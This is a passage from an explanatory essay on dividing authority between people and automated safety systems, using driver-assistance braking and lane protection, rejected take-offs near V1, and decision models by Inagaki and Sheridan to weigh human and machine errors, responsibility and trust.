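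If the computer is wrong about the traffic, hard protection stops a safe lane change, soft protection allows it with some effort, and a warning is only a nuisance. If the computer is wrong about the driver's intention, a warning can be more intrusive than protection, because a driver who isn't trying to change lanes will hear the warning but may never notice that the wheel would have resisted.

These errors are harder to avoid than errors in braking, because the computer has to predict what the driver intends before the driver acts, whereas in braking it can measure pressure on the pedal. Drivers also disagree about how large a gap is safe, so no single setting will suit them all.

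Soft protection is most useful if drivers override the machine mainly when it is wrong. In an invented example, the machine resists 1,000 lane changes, of which 900 are dangerous and 100 are safe. Drivers push through 10% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the safe ones. Compared with hard protection, soft protection lets 90 more dangerous lane changes happen and 80 more safe ones. Missing a lane change usually does a driver very little harm, so hard protection looks better here. But a few of those 80 drivers may be swerving to avoid something the computer has not detected, and hard protection could be fatal for them.

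In simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so drivers cannot have been objecting to false interventions. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Drivers would presumably be even less willing to accept a machine that sometimes blocked safe manoeuvres.

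Airbus prevents pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing lets pilots override them, according to the aviation site Avi-Go. Under the guidelines of a Japanese national project on safer cars, drivers should be able to override a system while it is acting.

A person can override a machine only if the machine stops opposing their input. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. During the approach, the pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to continue the descent by hand without properly cancelling the command. The computer treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and moved the stabiliser to counteract it. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft eventually stalled.

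### Engine failure close to the decision speed

A pilot whose engine fails during the take-off run has to choose between stopping on the runway and taking off on the remaining power. The choice depends on V1, a speed the crew works out beforehand from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is still below V1 and otherwise continue, because from V1 onwards there may not be enough runway left to stop.

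V1 is the speed by which the pilot must have taken the first action to stop, so the decision has to come earlier. According to Inagaki, the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), a Code7700 article for pilots, says manufacturers include an allowance for this reaction, which Gulfstream puts at between 1 and 1.25 seconds. The allowance covers the time before V1 and gives the pilot no extra time after that speed. Beginning to stop two seconds late adds about 500 feet to the stopping distance. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers about 440 feet in those two seconds.

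The simple rule is therefore misleading just below V1. Suppose that V1 is 150 knots, the aircraft is gaining 3 knots a second, and an engine fails at 148 knots. The aircraft will reach V1 in two-thirds of a second. A pilot who needs one second to respond, and who then stops because the engine failed below V1, will start stopping too late.

Real failures can also be confusing, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce some of the same symptoms as an engine failure. In Ivey Business Journal's *Did AI or Poor Design Nearly Crash Lou’s Airliner?*, a pilot describes a take-off in which an engine fire warning sounded just as the captain called "V1". The aircraft shook violently and swung to the right, and the pilot had to correct with the rudder.

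Designers can make the choice easier by withholding information. Inagaki describes aircraft that delay the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after V1. By then, the bell can no longer prompt the pilot to try to stop on the runway.

Inagaki also analysed whether a computer should make the decision. In his model, an alert may be false, the pilot may misunderstand it or hesitate, and the cost of a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. He compared the expected losses after an alert and proved, within this model, that the decision should be neither fully automatic nor always left to the pilot:

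- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that one alert in ten is false. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert, while the pilot recognises half of the false ones and continues. Far below V1, a needless stop is a loss of 1 unit, and there is enough runway that the pilot's slower response adds no loss. The expected loss per alert is 0.1 with the computer and 0.05 with the pilot, so the pilot should decide.

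Just below V1, a needless stop is harder on the aircraft and counts as a loss of 10 units, while a stop that begins too late and runs off the runway counts as a loss of 1,000. The computer's expected loss is now 1. The pilot's is 0.5 plus 1,000 times the chance of stopping too late, so the computer has the lower expected loss when that chance exceeds 1 in 2,000. The example favours the pilot by assuming that the pilot recognises false alerts as well under extreme time pressure as with time to spare.

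A better display could reduce the need for automation. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which displaying "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But "Abort" can be right when it appears and wrong a second later, which may affect pilots' trust in the system and confidence in themselves. The study therefore also tested a display that showed how soon the advice would expire.

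In a related experiment that year, improving the display was not enough on its own. People made more accurate decisions when authority could pass between them and the computer. That result supports Inagaki's analysis, although the experiment could not show how often alerts to a real crew would be false.

### Comparing a person's errors with a machine's

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general test of whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting a failure. Applying it requires knowing how often failures occur, how likely each is to miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions would be.

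If correct decisions cost nothing, the machine is the better choice when

*p* × (*m*ₕ − *m*ₐ) × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × (*f*ₐ − *f*ₕ) × cost of a false alarm

where *p* is the chance of a failure, *m*ₕ and *m*ₐ are the shares of failures that the human and the automation miss, and *f*ₕ and *f*ₐ are their false-alarm rates. A machine that does better on both kinds of error wins whatever the costs are. The costs matter only when the machine misses less but raises more false alarms, or the reverse.

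This test accounts for whether a decision is right but not how long it takes. Counting a late response as a miss adds response time to the test. In an invented example, failures occur in 1 of 1,000 cases. The person misses 5% of them and the machine 1%, but the machine gives false alarms 2% of the time and the person only 0.5%. The machine is worth using if a miss is more than about 375 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the person also responds too late to 20% of the failures they detect, the break-even point falls to about 65 times.

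The numbers for these calculations are hard to find. Because failures are rare, there is little evidence of how often the person or the machine misses them. Laboratory studies can show how people respond to false alarms, but not how common false alarms will be in service. A calculation can still show which unknowns matter most. In the braking illustration, a tenfold error in the false-detection rate changes the break-even point as much as a tenfold error in the share of late drivers.

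The best level of automation also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki and colleagues simulated a reactor crew dealing with a burst tube in a steam generator. The crew and the automation finished soonest on average at level 6, where the computer acted unless the operator objected. Operators had the lightest mental workload at level 7, where the computer acted first and told them afterwards.

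Laboratory tests of who should switch the automation on have also had mixed results. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they decided this themselves. In others, the computer made the decision better when workload rose suddenly, and tired participants often failed to switch on automation they were supposed to use. Letting people decide therefore seems to work best when they are alert and have time, which is not the situation automatic takeover is meant for.

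### Who is responsible

Automatic action is hard to reconcile with rules that make a person responsible for everything. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. Automatic braking fits this rule less easily than a warning does, because the computer chooses and carries out the action instead of leaving the decision to the driver.

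Inagaki and Sheridan reply that formal authority is not a good enough reason to blame someone who had almost no time to act. The engineer Amy Pritchett also worries about giving people responsibility without real control, but her concern is with supervising machines. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, she says that people cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, yet designers expect them to supervise increasingly complex machines and step in immediately when something goes wrong. Letting the machine act in an emergency solves the problem of having too little time to act, but it can make supervision harder if the person must then judge within seconds whether the machine was right.

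Inagaki proposes that operators could approve certain life-saving actions in advance. They would still authorise these actions, but at a time when they could think about them. This is a reasonable compromise for a pilot who has trained with the system and understands when it acts, but it is much less convincing for a car owner who has never read the manual.

The case for automatic action is strongest when the machine completes an action the person has clearly decided on. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning that they were about to hit a mountain. The pilot immediately pulled up and applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft and help it descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that an automatic system could have prevented this by retracting the speed brakes when the pilot demanded full thrust. A pilot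 would almost never want full thrust and speed brakes at the same time, so such a system would rarely act wrongly, and it would not need to judge whether the pilot's decision was right.

### Trust and over-reliance

People who distrust a system may switch it off or fight it. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that could take safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust held up when the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall when it was highly reliable but occasionally made mistakes. Trust also fell when participants wrongly disagreed with the automation. The same three researchers published another experiment on trust and time-critical faults in 2000.

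A machine may therefore lose people's trust even if it outperforms them. Making it more accurate helps only partly, because people also need to see why it acted.

How reliable a machine seems also depends on what its users see. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that automated advice can be worse than none if it is less than about 70 to 75% reliable. The computer in the braking illustration detects 99% of dangers, but it would seem wrong most of the time to the driver, because danger is so rare that only about 9% of its warnings are genuine.

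People can also trust a machine too much. Chris Wickens, who studies how people use automation, compares it to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, because more automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails. O'Hara and Higgins are more optimistic about automation that adjusts how much it does to suit the situation. They found that it generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the machine was doing, and limited research suggested that it also helped them notice failures and recover.

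Inagaki reported in 2011 that manufacturers had designed the automatic pre-crash braking system to make collisions less severe instead of preventing them, because Japanese authorities feared that drivers would otherwise rely on it too much and stop paying attention.

Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking in this way. They rarely see it work, it acts for only a few seconds, and they gain nothing useful by leaving those seconds to the machine. Drivers are more likely to rely on systems that drive for long periods, because they see them work every day and can use the time for something else. The operator in Tempe was supervising a system of this kind.

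The better the machine, the more over-reliance it would take to cancel its benefit. In the braking illustration, the system prevents 98% of the accidents that would follow if nobody braked, so drivers would have to miss about fifty times as many dangers as they did without it to cancel the benefit. If the system prevented only half of those accidents, they would have to miss only twice as many. Deliberately weakening the system may reduce reliance, but it also leaves drivers who still rely on it much less protected.
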